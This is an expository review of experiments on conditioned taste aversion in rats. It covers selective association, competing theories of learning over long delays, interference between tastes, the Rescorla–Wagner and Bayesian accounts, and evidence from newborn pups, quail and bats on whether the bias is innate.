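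The experimenters gave 24 rats a daily drinking session for 20 days and made them ill on 10 of those days with apomorphine injections. For half of the rats, a salty or a sweet taste distinguished the sick days from the safe ones, and a clicker sounded every day when they touched the spout. For the other half, the clicker sounded only on sick days and the taste never changed. Within each half, some rats received the injection two minutes into the session and others 45 minutes after it ended.

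The rats that could use the taste soon drank less on sick days, even with the delay. The rats that could use only the clicker drank about the same on sick and safe days throughout. With six rats in each group and only 10 illnesses, Larsen and Hyde did not rule out slower learning from the clicker, but they saw no sign of it.

Larsen and Hyde also found something they had not seen reported before. The rats with the unchanging taste kept drinking it, even though it was new to them and they became ill on half of the days they drank it. Those that received the immediate injection drank less at first, but their intake then levelled off. Larsen and Hyde suggested that this tolerance stops rats from rejecting a food because of an occasional coincidence. If they are right, selectivity does not make a rat blame every taste that comes before an illness, because safe experiences with the taste also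 count.

Schachtman and colleagues note that repeatedly pairing a sight or sound with illness ordinarily produces some avoidance, and they cite indirect tests that have revealed weak associations of the same kind. These results suggest that selectivity is a matter of degree. Martin Seligman introduced the term "preparedness" in 1970 for this variation, in which an animal learns a prepared association after few pairings and a contraprepared one slowly and weakly, if at all.

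The location of the cue matters too. Galef and Dalrymple (1981), in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, found that after illness rats developed stronger aversions to the look of the food than to the look of the food bin or the feeding chamber. This supported an earlier proposal by Testa and Ternes that a cue is easier to link with illness when it is close to the food. Lights may therefore have been weak cues in other experiments partly because the lamp was not on the food. Location can't be the whole explanation, because pellet size is a property of the food, and in the 1968 experiment illness did not make rats avoid pellets by size.

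Rats also connect places with illness. *Stimulus variables influencing conditioned suppression of copulatory behavior in male rats* describes male rats that received lithium after each time in a test chamber and later showed less sexual behaviour. An almond odour paired with lithium also suppressed it. When the injection came 24 hours after each exposure to a female, the rats' sexual behaviour did not change, so the effect depended on timing.

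Another sign of place learning is that rats that have been ill several times before they meet a new flavour acquire a weaker aversion to it, but only if the surroundings in which they were ill are present. The traditional explanation, which de Brugada and colleagues (2021) describe, is that the rats already link the surroundings with illness, and this prevents them from learning about the flavour.

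But a rat's aversion to a light after lithium may not always come from nausea. Berk and Miller (1978), in *LiCl-induced aversions to audiovisual cues*, distinguished pain in the skin and muscles from pain in the internal organs. In their account, rats connect skin and muscle pain with a cue only over short gaps, and this pain mainly affects how they move about. Rats connect internal pain with a cue over short or long gaps, and it mainly affects eating and drinking. An injection can hurt as well as sicken, so a rat that becomes wary of a light soon after an injection may have learned about the pain.

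A taste can also help an animal learn about a weaker cue, as Palmerino and her colleagues found with smell. Garcia describes a similar effect on vision in hawks. Hawks that became ill after eating a black mouse refused both black and white mice, so they had not learned to use the colour. When the black mouse also had a distinctive taste, the hawks retreated from the next black mouse on sight and still ate white ones. Pigeons that drank blue water before an illness learned little about the colour, but those that drank blue, salty water strongly avoided blue water afterwards, even without the salt. These birds could therefore use sight to avoid a poisonous food, but they learned to do so readily only when the food or water also had a distinctive taste.

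### How few experiments test the full pattern

Most of the experiments on lights, sounds and places paired them only with illness. Such an experiment can't show whether a cue is hard to associate with illness in particular or is weak in general, unless other evidence shows that the cue works well with shock. Schachtman and colleagues had that evidence for their tone from earlier work in their laboratory.

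In 2015 Domjan estimated that fewer than a dozen of the roughly 3,000 published reports on taste aversion had used the full design, with two kinds of cue and two kinds of outcome. Garcia's group published two of them and Domjan's group five, including work with newborn rats that bears on whether the selectivity is inborn. Most of the direct evidence for the selectivity, one of the best-known findings in the psychology of learning, therefore comes from two laboratories.

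Domjan argues that comparing learning about poison with learning about pain makes little sense in terms of an animal's natural life. The first belongs to the study of how animals choose food, and the second to the study of how they defend themselves against predators. Garcia and Koelling put the two in one experiment to test a theory meant to cover both.

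## Why events during the delay seldom take the blame

Rats ignore most of what happens between a drink and the sickness that follows it, because they rarely connect events such as lights or sounds with illness. But a rat that meets a second new taste during the delay often blames that taste and avoids the earlier one less. Psychologists call this interference, meaning that competition from other events weakens the link between a cue and an outcome. Many of their papers call it overshadowing.

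In a 1971 book chapter, which Kwok and Boakes describe in their review, Samuel Revusky showed that a second taste during the delay can weaken the aversion to the first. His rats drank 2 millilitres of saccharin solution. Fifteen minutes later, some drank diluted vinegar and the others drank water. All received a fairly large dose of lithium 75 minutes after the saccharin. After two days with only water to drink, the rats could choose between saccharin and coffee. Those that had drunk vinegar avoided saccharin less than those that had drunk water, and stronger vinegar had a larger effect. One illness was enough to show this, and under some conditions the vinegar prevented the saccharin aversion completely. Both groups waited the same 75 minutes, so the passage of time can't explain the difference.

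### Three explanations of the delay gradient

Revusky's result bears on why aversions weaken as the gap between taste and illness grows, a pattern called the delay gradient. The oldest explanation, which psychologists call trace decay, is that the rat's memory of the taste fades. In the traditional version, which Barnes sets out, a light that has gone off leaves a trace for a while, like an afterimage, and the animal links the outcome with whatever remains of the trace. To explain taste aversion, the trace has to last for hours, and it has to be in the brain, given the evidence against a lingering aftertaste.

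Revusky thought that delay does not in itself impair learning. As Barnes explains his argument, the rat in an ordinary experiment on delayed learning experiences a stream of sights, sounds and movements, though the experimenter treats the cue and the outcome as the only two events. The rat has no reason to connect two events far apart when so many others lie closer together. Any event in the gap can become linked with the cue or the outcome, and either link weakens the one the experimenter is looking for. Longer gaps contain more events, so learning declines.

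In Revusky's theory of concurrent interference, how much an event interferes with learning depends on how noticeable it is and how relevant it is to the outcome. "Relevance" is his term for the selectivity that Garcia and Koelling found. Many relevant sights and sounds occur even in the few seconds before a shock, whereas a laboratory rat may meet no new tastes all afternoon before an illness. Revusky therefore used this selectivity to explain how rats can learn taste aversions despite long delays. He added that events between the taste and the illness should interfere more than events before the taste or after the illness.

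Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, proposed that the gradient reflects learning, not forgetting. A rat treats any new food as possibly dangerous, then gradually reclassifies the taste as probably harmless as hours pass without illness, a process they called learned safety. After a long enough gap, the rat still remembers the drink but no longer readily blames it. They suggested that aversions can form over hours because rats are very slow to learn that tastes are safe.

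Each theory implies a different outcome when an experimenter changes what happens in the gap:

| Change to the experiment | Trace decay | Concurrent interference | Learned safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer gap with no rival events | Weaker aversion | No change | Weaker aversion |
| A second new taste in the gap | No reason for a change | Weaker aversion | No reason for a change |
| The same taste again shortly before the illness | At least as strong as after a short gap | No reason to be weaker than after a short gap | Weaker than after a short gap |

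### The same taste twice

Kalat and Rozin designed an experiment around the last row of that table. They let rats drink a solution, then gave them lithium through a stomach tube. Some rats drank once, either half an hour, four hours or 24 hours before the lithium. Others drank twice, four hours and half an hour before it. If the memory of a taste fades, the later drink should refresh it, and the earlier drink could only strengthen the link with illness. If the rat is learning that the taste is safe, the later drink should not undo what it learned during the three and a half hours without harm after the first.

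They ran the experiment twice with casein hydrolysate (broken-down milk protein), once with sucrose and once with salt, using 40 or 48 rats each time. For salt they shortened the delays, giving the two drinks 105 and 15 minutes before the lithium. In all four experiments, the rats that drank twice developed a significantly weaker aversion than the rats that drank only shortly before the illness (p-values from 0.001 to about 0.05).

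The rats that drank twice behaved much like those that drank only once, four hours before poisoning. In one casein experiment, the median intakes at the test were 7.5 millilitres for rats that drank twice, 5.75 for those that drank only four hours before poisoning, and 17 for those poisoned a day after drinking. The difference between the first two groups was not significant. The strength of the aversion seems to have depended on how long before poisoning the rat first tasted the solution.

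The experiment is strong evidence against trace decay, but it supports learned safety less directly. It shows that a harmless drink weakens the aversion a rat forms when it later drinks the same taste again and falls ill. Kalat and Rozin inferred that the same learning weakens the aversion when the rat drinks only once and falls ill four hours later. The close match between the two groups makes this plausible, but something else could weaken the single-drink aversion by about the same amount. Revusky had allowed that events during the delay might become linked with the taste as well as with the illness, so a defender of his theory could say that the early drink had already become linked with other things. However, learned safety required the result of the experiment, while Revusky's theory did not.

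Deutsch's finding that a larger drink weakens the aversion only at the longer delays also fits learned safety, since rats may learn more about the safety of a drink when they drink more of it. Deutsch proposed that learned safety dominates at long delays and some other process at short ones.

### Why a new taste takes the blame before a familiar one

A rat needs very little experience to treat a taste as familiar. Kalat and Rozin let rats drink sucrose three times, once or not at all in the days before a poisoning. They did the same with casein hydrolysate, giving it seven times, once or not at all. They also compared rats that drank casein once, either a day or three weeks before the poisoning. For the poisoning itself, every rat drank the test solution for two and a half minutes and received lithium half an hour later.

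Every group of rats that knew the solution drank more of it at the test than rats for which it had been new, although one of the six comparisons narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. One earlier drink protected the taste about as well as three or seven, and a drink three weeks earlier protected it about as well as one the day before.

This is another problem for trace decay. In earlier work by the same researchers, rats that became ill six hours after drinking sucrose developed no significant aversion to it, so on the trace theory their memory of the taste was almost gone by then. Yet a rat that drank sucrose once still treated it as familiar two days later. A defender of the theory could answer that a rat keeps two records of a taste, a lasting one that makes it familiar and a fading one that can become linked with illness. They would then have to explain why a fresh drink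 half an hour before the lithium did not restore the fading record.

Familiarity also affects which of two tastes takes the blame. Kalat and Rozin cite three studies, the earliest by Revusky and Bedarf in 1967, in which rats consumed a new item and a familiar one before becoming ill. The rats developed a much stronger aversion to the new item, even when they consumed the familiar one closer to the illness. The experiment with saccharin and anise gave the same result.

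Blaming the most recent taste would be wrong in these cases, and novelty is usually the better guide. A food the rat has eaten for weeks without harm could have caused the illness only if something about it had changed, but the rat has no such experience with a new food. Learned safety explains the rats' choice directly, since they have already learned that the familiar taste is harmless. Revusky's explanation was that a familiar event is a weak competitor, so it interferes little even when it comes last. His experiments had shown that a new taste during the delay interferes more than a familiar one.

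Rats can still learn strong aversions to familiar solutions under suitable conditions. Kalat and Rozin describe such a rat as in conflict, because both safety and illness have followed the taste.

Kalat and Rozin also compared the effect with latent inhibition, which researchers had found in experiments with shock. An animal that first meets a light or tone with no consequence is slow to connect that cue with shock later. Rescorla's work suggested that the animal has learned that the cue predicts nothing and pays less attention to it, rather than learning that the cue means "no shock". Rats might likewise learn that a familiar taste predicts nothing, rather than that it is safe. Kalat and Rozin left the question open, and noted that rats do not seem to lose interest in familiar tastes.

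How long familiarity lasts is less certain than their three-week result suggests. Kwok and Boakes tested whether a familiar taste still competed for blame. They let rats drink a dilute acid, which tastes sour, on two successive days, either just before the day of the illness or ten days before it. On the day of the illness, they gave the rats the acid between a sucrose drink and lithium. The acid interfered less than a new taste would have if the rats had drunk it recently, but as much as a new taste if they had drunk it ten days before. The two laboratories used different solutions and measures, and their disagreement is unresolved.

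### Emptying the gap

If delay does no harm in itself, a rat should be able to learn over any delay in which nothing relevant happens. Kalat and Rozin thought this was the weakest point in Revusky's theory. In work they published in 1971, aversions grew weaker with longer delays even when the rats had nothing to taste during the wait. Sights and sounds interfere little individually, and Kalat and Rozin argued that even their combined effect could hardly account for the decline. In the same work, three new and very noticeable solutions given during the delay produced relatively little interference.

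In 1985 Michael Domjan made the related complaint that nobody had identified the events that supposedly interfere in a typical experiment, so interference could explain the gradient only after the fact. Kwok and Boakes suggested that the rats' ordinary dry food might interfere. In their laboratory, and apparently in most others, rats have this food throughout the delay. Its taste is very familiar, but if familiarity never fully removes a taste's capacity to interfere, every mouthful might take a little of the blame.

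Kwok and Boakes also found that a smell or flavour can interfere by reminding the rat of something else. They gave rats almond flavour mixed with the sour acid in two drinking sessions. Later the rats drank sucrose, then almond-flavoured water 35 minutes afterwards, and received lithium 55 minutes after the sucrose. These rats avoided sucrose less than rats that had previously tasted the almond and the acid separately. Kwok and Boakes concluded that the almond reminded the rats of the acid, and that this memory competed with the sucrose for blame. After six sessions instead of two, the rats avoided sucrose more, perhaps because the almond had itself become unpleasant. That explanation came after the result, but the researchers found the same pattern with vanilla. A rat waiting in its home cage may therefore meet odours and sounds that interfere only because it connects them with food.

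In 1972 Rozin and Ree anaesthetised rats between the taste and the poison, and the rats learned aversions over longer delays than those that usually allow learning. An unconscious rat meets few rival events and may also learn little about whether the drink was safe, so the result fits both theories. Kalat and Rozin considered this result hard to reconcile with passive fading, because a memory that simply decays should do so whether or not the rat is awake.

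Cooling complicates that argument. *Extended Lowered Body Temperature Increases the Effective CS-US Interval* describes an experiment that lowered rats' body temperature before a three-hour wait, normally too long for them to learn an aversion in this procedure. Half the rats then recovered at room temperature, about 20°C, and half in an incubator at 30°C. The room-temperature rats stayed cold through the wait and learned an aversion, while the incubator rats warmed up quickly and did not. The proposed explanation is that cold slows a metabolic clock that the rat uses to time the interval. But a chemical trace would probably also fade more slowly in a cold brain, and a cold rat might learn more slowly that a taste is safe. If anaesthesia also cooled Rozin and Ree's rats, their result may be weaker evidence against trace decay than Kalat and Rozin thought.

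### When and where a rival taste competes

Kwok and Boakes review experiments, most from their own laboratory in Sydney, that examine interference in more detail than Revusky's did. Slightly thirsty rats drink 8 per cent sucrose, which is new to them, for five minutes in a drinking chamber and then return to their home cages. Fifty minutes after the sucrose, they go back to a drinking chamber for five minutes with either the sour acid or water. All the rats receive lithium 65 minutes after the sucrose. When offered sucrose again some days later, the rats that had drunk acid drink more than those that had drunk water.

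The laboratory gave rats acid either 10 or 50 minutes after sucrose, with eight rats in each group. The acid weakened the sucrose aversion in both groups, but the later acid weakened it more. Most theories would not have predicted this. If a rival taste works by disturbing the memory of sucrose before that memory has settled, the earlier acid should have weakened the aversion more.

Kwok and Boakes cite two older studies with similar results. In 1985 Cannon and colleagues gave rats saccharin, then coffee-flavoured water up to 30 minutes later, and lithium 35 minutes after the saccharin. The coffee interfered most when it came close to the lithium. In 1988 Kaye and colleagues reported that a sucrose drink interfered with an aversion to vinegar when given three and a half hours after the vinegar, half an hour before the lithium, but not when given immediately after the vinegar.

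Another Sydney experiment kept the sucrose and the acid 50 minutes apart and varied only when the rats received lithium, either 65 or 95 minutes after the sucrose. The rats that waited longer avoided the sucrose more and the acid less. The longer delay had weakened the acid as a rival, so the sucrose took more of the blame. Neither trace decay nor learned safety can explain this result without extra assumptions, because under both theories the longer delay should have weakened the aversion to sucrose. The experiment was small, though, again with eight rats in each group, and the difference only just reached significance.

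A new place can also weaken a taste aversion if the rat was there just before the illness. Rats that spent five minutes in an unfamiliar steel cage immediately before the lithium injection later avoided sucrose less. The cage had no detectable effect if they already knew it or had left it ten minutes before the injection. Rats usually learn little about the connection between places and illness, so a weak competing cue may need to be both new and very recent to take any blame.

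Events before the target taste, by contrast, have little effect after one illness. Revusky reported some evidence that they interfere with the aversion, but two later studies, including one by Kwok and colleagues in 2012, found no good evidence of this after a single pairing of taste and illness. The 2012 study did find interference after two pairings, when a salt drink or a new cage came before the sucrose. These results fit Revusky's proposal that competing events between the taste and the illness matter most.

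Revusky also proposed that events in one place interfere little with a link between events in another, a principle he called situational relevance. He drew on early data from Lett's T-maze and had no evidence from taste aversion. Barnes describes a later test with a two-minute delay, in which Lett left rats in their chosen arm of the maze for 0, 15 or 60 seconds and then moved them to their home cages for the rest of the delay. The longer the rats stayed in the maze, the worse they learned. The marking account also explains this, since rats that stayed longer in the arm were picked up later after their choice.

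Kwok and Boakes therefore tested the idea with tastes. Acid drunk in the chamber where the rats had drunk sucrose interfered more than acid drunk in a visibly different chamber where they had only drunk water. The result appeared again in a larger experiment that combined this change of chamber with earlier experience of the acid. That earlier experience also mattered less if the rats had first drunk the acid in one chamber and then drank it in another during the delay. Rats apparently associated a familiar taste with illness more readily when they drank it in an unfamiliar setting.

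### How two tastes can compete after one illness

Most psychologists explain competition between cues with a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It treats learning as the correction of a prediction error. After each pairing of cues with an outcome, the link between a cue and the outcome changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between a cue and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in it. α is how noticeable the cue is, and β is how quickly the outcome produces learning. λ is the strongest link the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of the existing links for all the cues present. The term in brackets, λ − ΣV, is the part of the outcome the animal did not expect. If other cues already predict the illness, this term is small, and each cue gains little strength.

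The model does not predict Revusky's finding that vinegar interferes after a single illness. Before the first illness, no taste is associated with illness, so ΣV is zero and each taste gains as much associative strength as it would alone. In the model, tastes can begin to compete only at the second illness.

Kwok and Boakes propose that a single illness consists of several bouts of nausea, each of which acts as a separate learning trial. The nausea brings back memories of earlier events. Memories of food and drink return more strongly and last longer than others, especially if the food or drink was new. The first bout links all of these memories with nausea to different degrees. The second bout is then less surprising, and the remaining learning is divided among the tastes.

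As an invented example, let λ be 100 and let αβ be 0.3 for sucrose. For acid, let αβ be 0.3 if the rat drank it early in the gap and 0.5 if shortly before the lithium. Suppose there are two bouts. With late acid, the first bout adds 0.3 × (100 − 0) = 30 to sucrose and 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50 to acid. The sum is now 80, so the second bout adds only 0.3 × (100 − 80) = 6 to sucrose, which finishes at 36.

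| | Sucrose alone | Early acid | Late acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucrose after the first bout | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sum of all links after the first bout | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Gain for sucrose in the second bout | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Sucrose after the second bout | 51 | 42 | 36 |

With only one bout, sucrose would finish at 30 in every column and the acid would make no difference. With two bouts, the order matches the experiments, and late acid interferes most. The calculation leaves out the rat's other memories, such as its dry food and the handling before the injection, each of which would take a small share.

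This explanation relies heavily on the value of 0.5 for late acid. To justify it, Kwok and Boakes assume that minor events during the delay gradually weaken the link between a taste and nausea, so a late taste is affected less. Their explanation of timing therefore depends on an explanation of the delay gradient that nobody had yet tested directly. They extend the same reasoning to place. A rat that has just drunk sucrose in a chamber finds acid there more surprising than acid elsewhere, and a surprising taste is easier to blame. They call their account speculative, and it assumes, without explaining why, that nausea brings back memories of food more than other memories.

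Competing theories fit the timing results less well. In Wagner's 1981 theory, tastes compete for space in a limited short-term memory. This allows interference after one illness, but when the Sydney researchers simulated it, an early competing taste interfered more than a late one, the reverse of what rats show. John Pearce's theory, in which an animal treats cues as a single combined event, can also explain interference after one illness, but Kwok and Boakes find it implausible for two drinks 50 minutes apart.

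Ralph Miller's comparator theory proposes instead that the rat learns to blame both tastes fully and shows less dislike of the earlier one only because it compares the two at the test. If so, removing the aversion to the rival taste should increase the aversion to the earlier one. Schachtman, Kasprow and colleagues tested this in *Extinction of the overshadowing CS after overshadowing in conditioned taste aversion* by extinguishing rats' aversion to the rival, presenting it without illness until the aversion faded. The aversion to the earlier taste did not increase. Kwok and Boakes obtained the same result with acid and sucrose. The rats had evidently learned a weaker link between the earlier taste and illness.

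### What each theory leaves unexplained

Trace decay explains the least. It does not explain why vinegar weakens a saccharin aversion, why a fresh drink fails to restore an old one, or why delaying the lithium can strengthen an aversion. Kwok and Boakes add an argument from experiments in which rats taste one flavour and then another, and are later made averse to the second. The aversion spreads to the first flavour only if the two tastes came within a few seconds of each other. If taste memories faded over hours, Kwok and Boakes argue, rats should link two tastes over hours too. This assumes that rats link two tastes in the same way as they link a taste with illness, which the evidence for selective association gives some reason to doubt.

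Some record of the taste must survive, whichever theory is right. *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, a study from 2015, found aversions when lithium came up to eight hours after saccharin but not at 20 hours. The results fell into two clusters, one for delays of one to three hours and one for four to eight. If the stored trace changes between those ranges, that would fit a memory that fades in stages. It would also fit learned safety, because Kalat and Rozin supposed that the trace survives and the rat reclassifies it.

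Revusky's theory explains the vinegar results and much of the Sydney work, but it has trouble explaining the results from rats that drink the same solution twice and the gradients that appear when no tastes are available. Newborn rats show the selectivity but cannot learn over long delays, which suggests that selectivity alone does not make such learning possible. Learned safety explains the repeated-drink results and why rats tend to blame new tastes. Kalat and Rozin admitted that learned safety needed further assumptions to explain why rival tastes interfere, why some tastes and stronger poisons produce larger aversions, and how rats learn to avoid familiar drinks.

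None of the three theories explains why aversions seem weaker when illness comes almost immediately after the taste. Each implies that learning should be strongest then, because the memory is fresh, few competing events have occurred, and the rat has had no time to learn that the drink is safe.

The theories are partly compatible. Kalat and Rozin thought Revusky's explanation was "probably valid in part", and familiarity also matters in Kwok and Boakes's account, where nausea revives a familiar taste less strongly than a new one. That could also explain why an earlier drink on the same day protects a taste. The Sydney laboratory's later timing experiments show more clearly how rival events compete, but they don't settle whether a delay without such events would weaken the aversion. A direct test would compare rats that keep their dry food during the delay with rats that lose it. If interference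 causes the gradient, the rats without food should learn the stronger aversion. Kwok and Boakes were running that experiment in 2015, and as far as they knew nobody had tried it before.

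## What an innate prior is, and the evidence that rats have one

Adult rats come to the laboratory more likely to blame an illness on a taste than on a light or a sound. They could be born with this bias or learn it while growing up, since a rat has eaten many meals before an experimenter first makes it ill. If they learn it, an adult rat's fast learning depends on slower learning earlier in life.

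A prior is what a learner assumes about which causes are plausible before it considers the evidence at hand. A prior is innate if it does not depend on the animal's own experience of the relation in question. A rat with an innate prior about illness would favour tastes as the cause even if it had never felt ill after eating. The prior need not be present at birth, because it could appear as the rat matures, even if it has learned nothing about food. Later experience may change it.

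Rats also learn priors from their own experience. A rat that has drunk sucrose once without harm is slower to blame sucrose for a later illness. It is harder to tell whether the broader bias towards blaming tastes as a class is learned or innate.

An innate prior also differs from an inborn dislike. The seeds of jojoba, a desert shrub, contain compounds that can release lethal cyanide. *Food aversion learning in kangaroo rats* (Daly, Rauschenberger and Behrends, 1982) describes offering these seeds to two species of kangaroo rat, a small desert rodent. None of the animals would try them, even after a day without food, including those reared in the laboratory and those of a species that does not live where jojoba grows. These animals did not have to learn that the seed was dangerous. An animal with an innate prior still has to fall ill to find out which food is harmful, but it has fewer candidates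 to consider.

### Preparedness and adaptive specialisation

Martin Seligman's idea of preparedness is close to an innate prior, because it ranks associations by how much experience an animal needs to learn them. Most laboratory conditioning takes a moderate number of pairings, so it counts as unprepared, between prepared and contraprepared.

Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described the 1970 article that introduced the idea as an attack on the principle of the tabula rasa, or blank slate. He also proposed that prepared and unprepared associations may follow different laws of learning and depend on different mechanisms in the body and mind.

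Seligman explained preparedness by evolution, but fast learning in an adult is evidence only of a prior, which could be innate or learned. An adult that has often felt ill after bad food, and never after a flash of light, would quickly learn to link a taste with illness even without an innate prior.

Seligman later used preparedness to explain why people fear snakes and heights more often than hammers or electrical outlets, which injure more people today. The evidence from experiments on human fear is mixed, according to a 2016 review. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published a clearer result with rhesus monkeys in 1990. They showed laboratory-reared monkeys videotapes of other monkeys reacting with fear. The viewers became afraid of snakes when the monkeys on the tape seemed to be reacting to toy snakes, but they did not become afraid of flowers when the same reactions seemed to be directed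 at flowers. The viewers had never met a snake before the experiment, so they could not have learned this bias from experience with snakes.

Rozin and Kalat (1971), in *Specific Hungers and Poison Avoidance as Adaptive Specializations of Learning*, started from the problems a wild rat has to solve, such as getting enough thiamine. A rat short of thiamine comes to prefer foods that contain it. They argued that learning could explain most such hungers if psychologists accepted two new principles, "belongingness" (their term for the special fit between tastes and illness) and learning over long delays. An adaptive specialisation here is a way of learning that natural selection has fitted to a particular problem.

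Belongingness corresponds to a prior, but the capacity to connect events hours apart does not. That capacity determines how far back the rat can look, not which events it finds plausible as causes. An innate prior also need not be an adaptation, since it could be a by-product of how the nervous system develops.

| Term | What it claims | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prior | The bias comes from the animal's own experience | Changing that experience changes the bias |
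| Innate prior | The bias does not depend on that experience | Animals without the experience have the bias |
| Preparedness | Evolution has made some associations easier to learn than others | Faster learning, plus evidence that evolution is the reason |
| Adaptive specialisation | Natural selection fitted a way of learning to a problem | Differences between species or generations that match the problems they face |

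### How a prior can outweigh a long delay

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to combine a prior with new evidence. When exactly one of several candidates caused an illness, the rule is

P(i) = wᵢLᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ

P(i) is the probability that candidate i was the cause. The weight wᵢ is how plausible that candidate was before the animal took the timing into account, and only the ratios between the weights matter. The likelihood Lᵢ is the probability that the illness would begin when it did if candidate i were the cause. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates and makes the probabilities add up to one.

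Suppose an animal eats familiar bread with a new sauce, later moves to a new room, and falls ill some hours after the meal, just after a light flashes. The weights and likelihoods below are made up for illustration.

| Candidate | Prior weight | Likelihood from the delay | Product | Probability | Probability if all weights are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sauce | 60 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 75% | 6% |
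| Familiar bread | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6% | 6% |
| New room | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 29% |
| Light just before the illness | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 13% | 59% |

The products add up to 8, so the sauce receives 6/8, or 75 per cent. If the prior weights were equal, only the timing would count, and the light would be the most likely cause, as the older learning theorists would have expected. The timing favours the light over the sauce by ten to one, so the prior must favour the sauce by more than ten to one for the animal to blame the sauce instead. Here it favours the sauce by 60 to one.

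The gap between the bread and the light is the part of this prior that might be innate, because it separates foods from other events. The gap between the sauce and the bread depends on experience, since the bread is familiar only because the animal has eaten it safely. A general tendency to suspect anything new could still be innate.

The weights also depend on the outcome. To match what rats do after an electric shock, the light would need a high weight and the sauce a low one. In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, each lick delivered the taste and the light together, so neither had an advantage in timing. Any difference in how much the rats blamed each one then has to come from the weights, unless rats also assume that different causes take different times to act, such as hours for food and an instant for a light.

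Rats do not seem to follow the rule exactly. Suppose the animal in the example falls ill again just after the same light, having eaten only its usual bread in its usual room. If one cause produced both illnesses, it cannot be the sauce or the new room. The light's product is now 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the bread's is 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05, which gives the light 95 per cent, so two illnesses are enough to overturn the prior. But Larsen and Hyde's rats showed no sign of an aversion to a clicker after ten illnesses that only the clicker had signalled. Either a rat's weight for clicks is far lower than the one in this example, or rats do not revise their suspicions this way.

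"Prior" therefore describes how rats behave, without implying that they compute probabilities. The Rescorla–Wagner model contains no probabilities, yet it would produce the same bias if the learning rate were high for taste paired with illness and very low for light paired with illness. The bias would also arise if nausea revives memories of food, as Kwok and Boakes suggest. Either mechanism could make a rat act as if it had given the sauce a weight of 60 and the light a weight of one.

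### What newborn rats can learn

Domjan describes an objection that the psychologist Testa raised in 1974, that adult rats could have learned their selectivity. Every meal produces sensations in the mouth followed by changes in the gut, which have little to do with what the rat sees or hears. Sights and sounds probably occur together with events at the surface of the body more often than with illness. By adulthood, a rat might have learned from thousands of such coincidences that tastes predict how its gut will feel and that sights and sounds do not.

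One way to test this is to rear rats in surroundings where every kind of cue is paired equally often with every kind of outcome, but Domjan considered that too hard to arrange. His group instead tested rats so young that they had had little chance to learn. The idea came from Abram Amsel and others, who had developed ways to train rats before weaning.

In 1980 Gemberling, Domjan and Amsel ran the crossed experiment on five-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears had not yet opened, so lights and sounds could not serve as cues. The experimenters infused saccharin solution into the mouths of some pups and placed others on smooth cardboard, then gave each pup either a shock to the skin or an injection of lithium chloride. They later measured how much saccharin solution a pup swallowed. To test for aversion to the cardboard, they put the pup in the middle of a chamber with cardboard on one side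 and terrycloth on the other, and timed how long it stayed on each.

Like adults, the pups that had been ill avoided the saccharin but not the cardboard, and those that had been shocked did the reverse. Gemberling and Domjan then used similar methods on pups one day after birth and reported the same pattern in 1982.

A one-day-old pup has already suckled, so it has some experience of taste and digestion. But anyone defending Testa's objection would have to explain how a single day of milk, or life in the womb, could teach a pup that illness goes with taste and pain goes with texture. Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible. In his 1988 review, Robert Rescorla still raised the possibility that animals bring existing associations to an experiment, and Domjan complains that he did not mention the work on pups.

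The evidence from pups covers less than the evidence from adults. The pups learned to connect shock with a texture, so their results can't show whether newborn rats are also biased towards connecting sights and sounds with pain. The results do show that the bias towards blaming tastes for illness appears almost immediately after birth.

Gemberling and Domjan also varied the delay, injecting separate groups of one-day-old pups with lithium immediately, 30 minutes or 90 minutes after the saccharin. Only the immediate injection produced an aversion. Shock produced an aversion to cardboard only if it came while the pup was still on the surface, not immediately afterwards or a minute later. All the pups in the lithium groups had tasted saccharin and been ill, so illness alone could not have caused the aversion.

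These delays are a problem for Revusky's interference theory, which says that rats can connect a taste with a much later illness because the sights, sounds and touches in between compete only weakly with the taste. One-day-old pups already associate illness with taste more readily than with touch, yet they fail to learn when the illness comes half an hour after the taste. This selectivity is therefore not enough for learning over long delays, though it may be necessary. A defender of the theory could suppose that some strong competitor occurs during a newborn's half hour, but would then need to identify it.

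Young pups probably lack the memory needed to learn over long delays. Domjan's group and Amsel's group found that the delay a pup can tolerate grows with age, in step with other kinds of working memory, the short-term store that an animal uses for a task in progress. In the example, a pup may give the sauce a high weight from birth, but the weight has no effect once the pup has forgotten the sauce.

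How long pups remember an aversion also changes with age. *Acquisition and extended retention of a conditioned taste aversion* (1982) reports experiments with rats up to 60 days old. Animals that were at least two to three weeks old when they learned an aversion still had it 25 days later. Younger pups also learned the aversion and kept it for several days, but then gradually lost it. The bias, the ability to learn across a long delay, and lasting memory thus seem to develop at different ages.

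### Animals that eat other things

If evolution produced the bias, animals that find food in other ways should have different biases. In 1971 Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral reported such a difference between rats and bobwhite quail, which feed by sight. Both species learned after one illness to avoid flavoured water when they received the drug that made them ill half an hour after drinking. The quail, unlike the rats, also learned to avoid water that had only been darkened with vegetable dye, and colour was a stronger cue for them than taste.

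Not all birds behave this way. The pigeons described earlier learned little about blue water unless it was also salty. The quail experiment used only illness as the outcome, so colour may be a strong cue for quail whatever follows it.

The common vampire bat is a more extreme case, because it eats nothing but blood. Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef (2003) compared it with three bat species that have broader diets, one that eats insects and two that eat fruit. Those three readily learned to avoid a new flavour that came before illness, but the vampire bat did not. A bat that lives on one food would gain little from refusing it after an illness, and could starve. Ratcliffe and colleagues interpreted the result as evidence that taste aversion is an adaptive specialisation.

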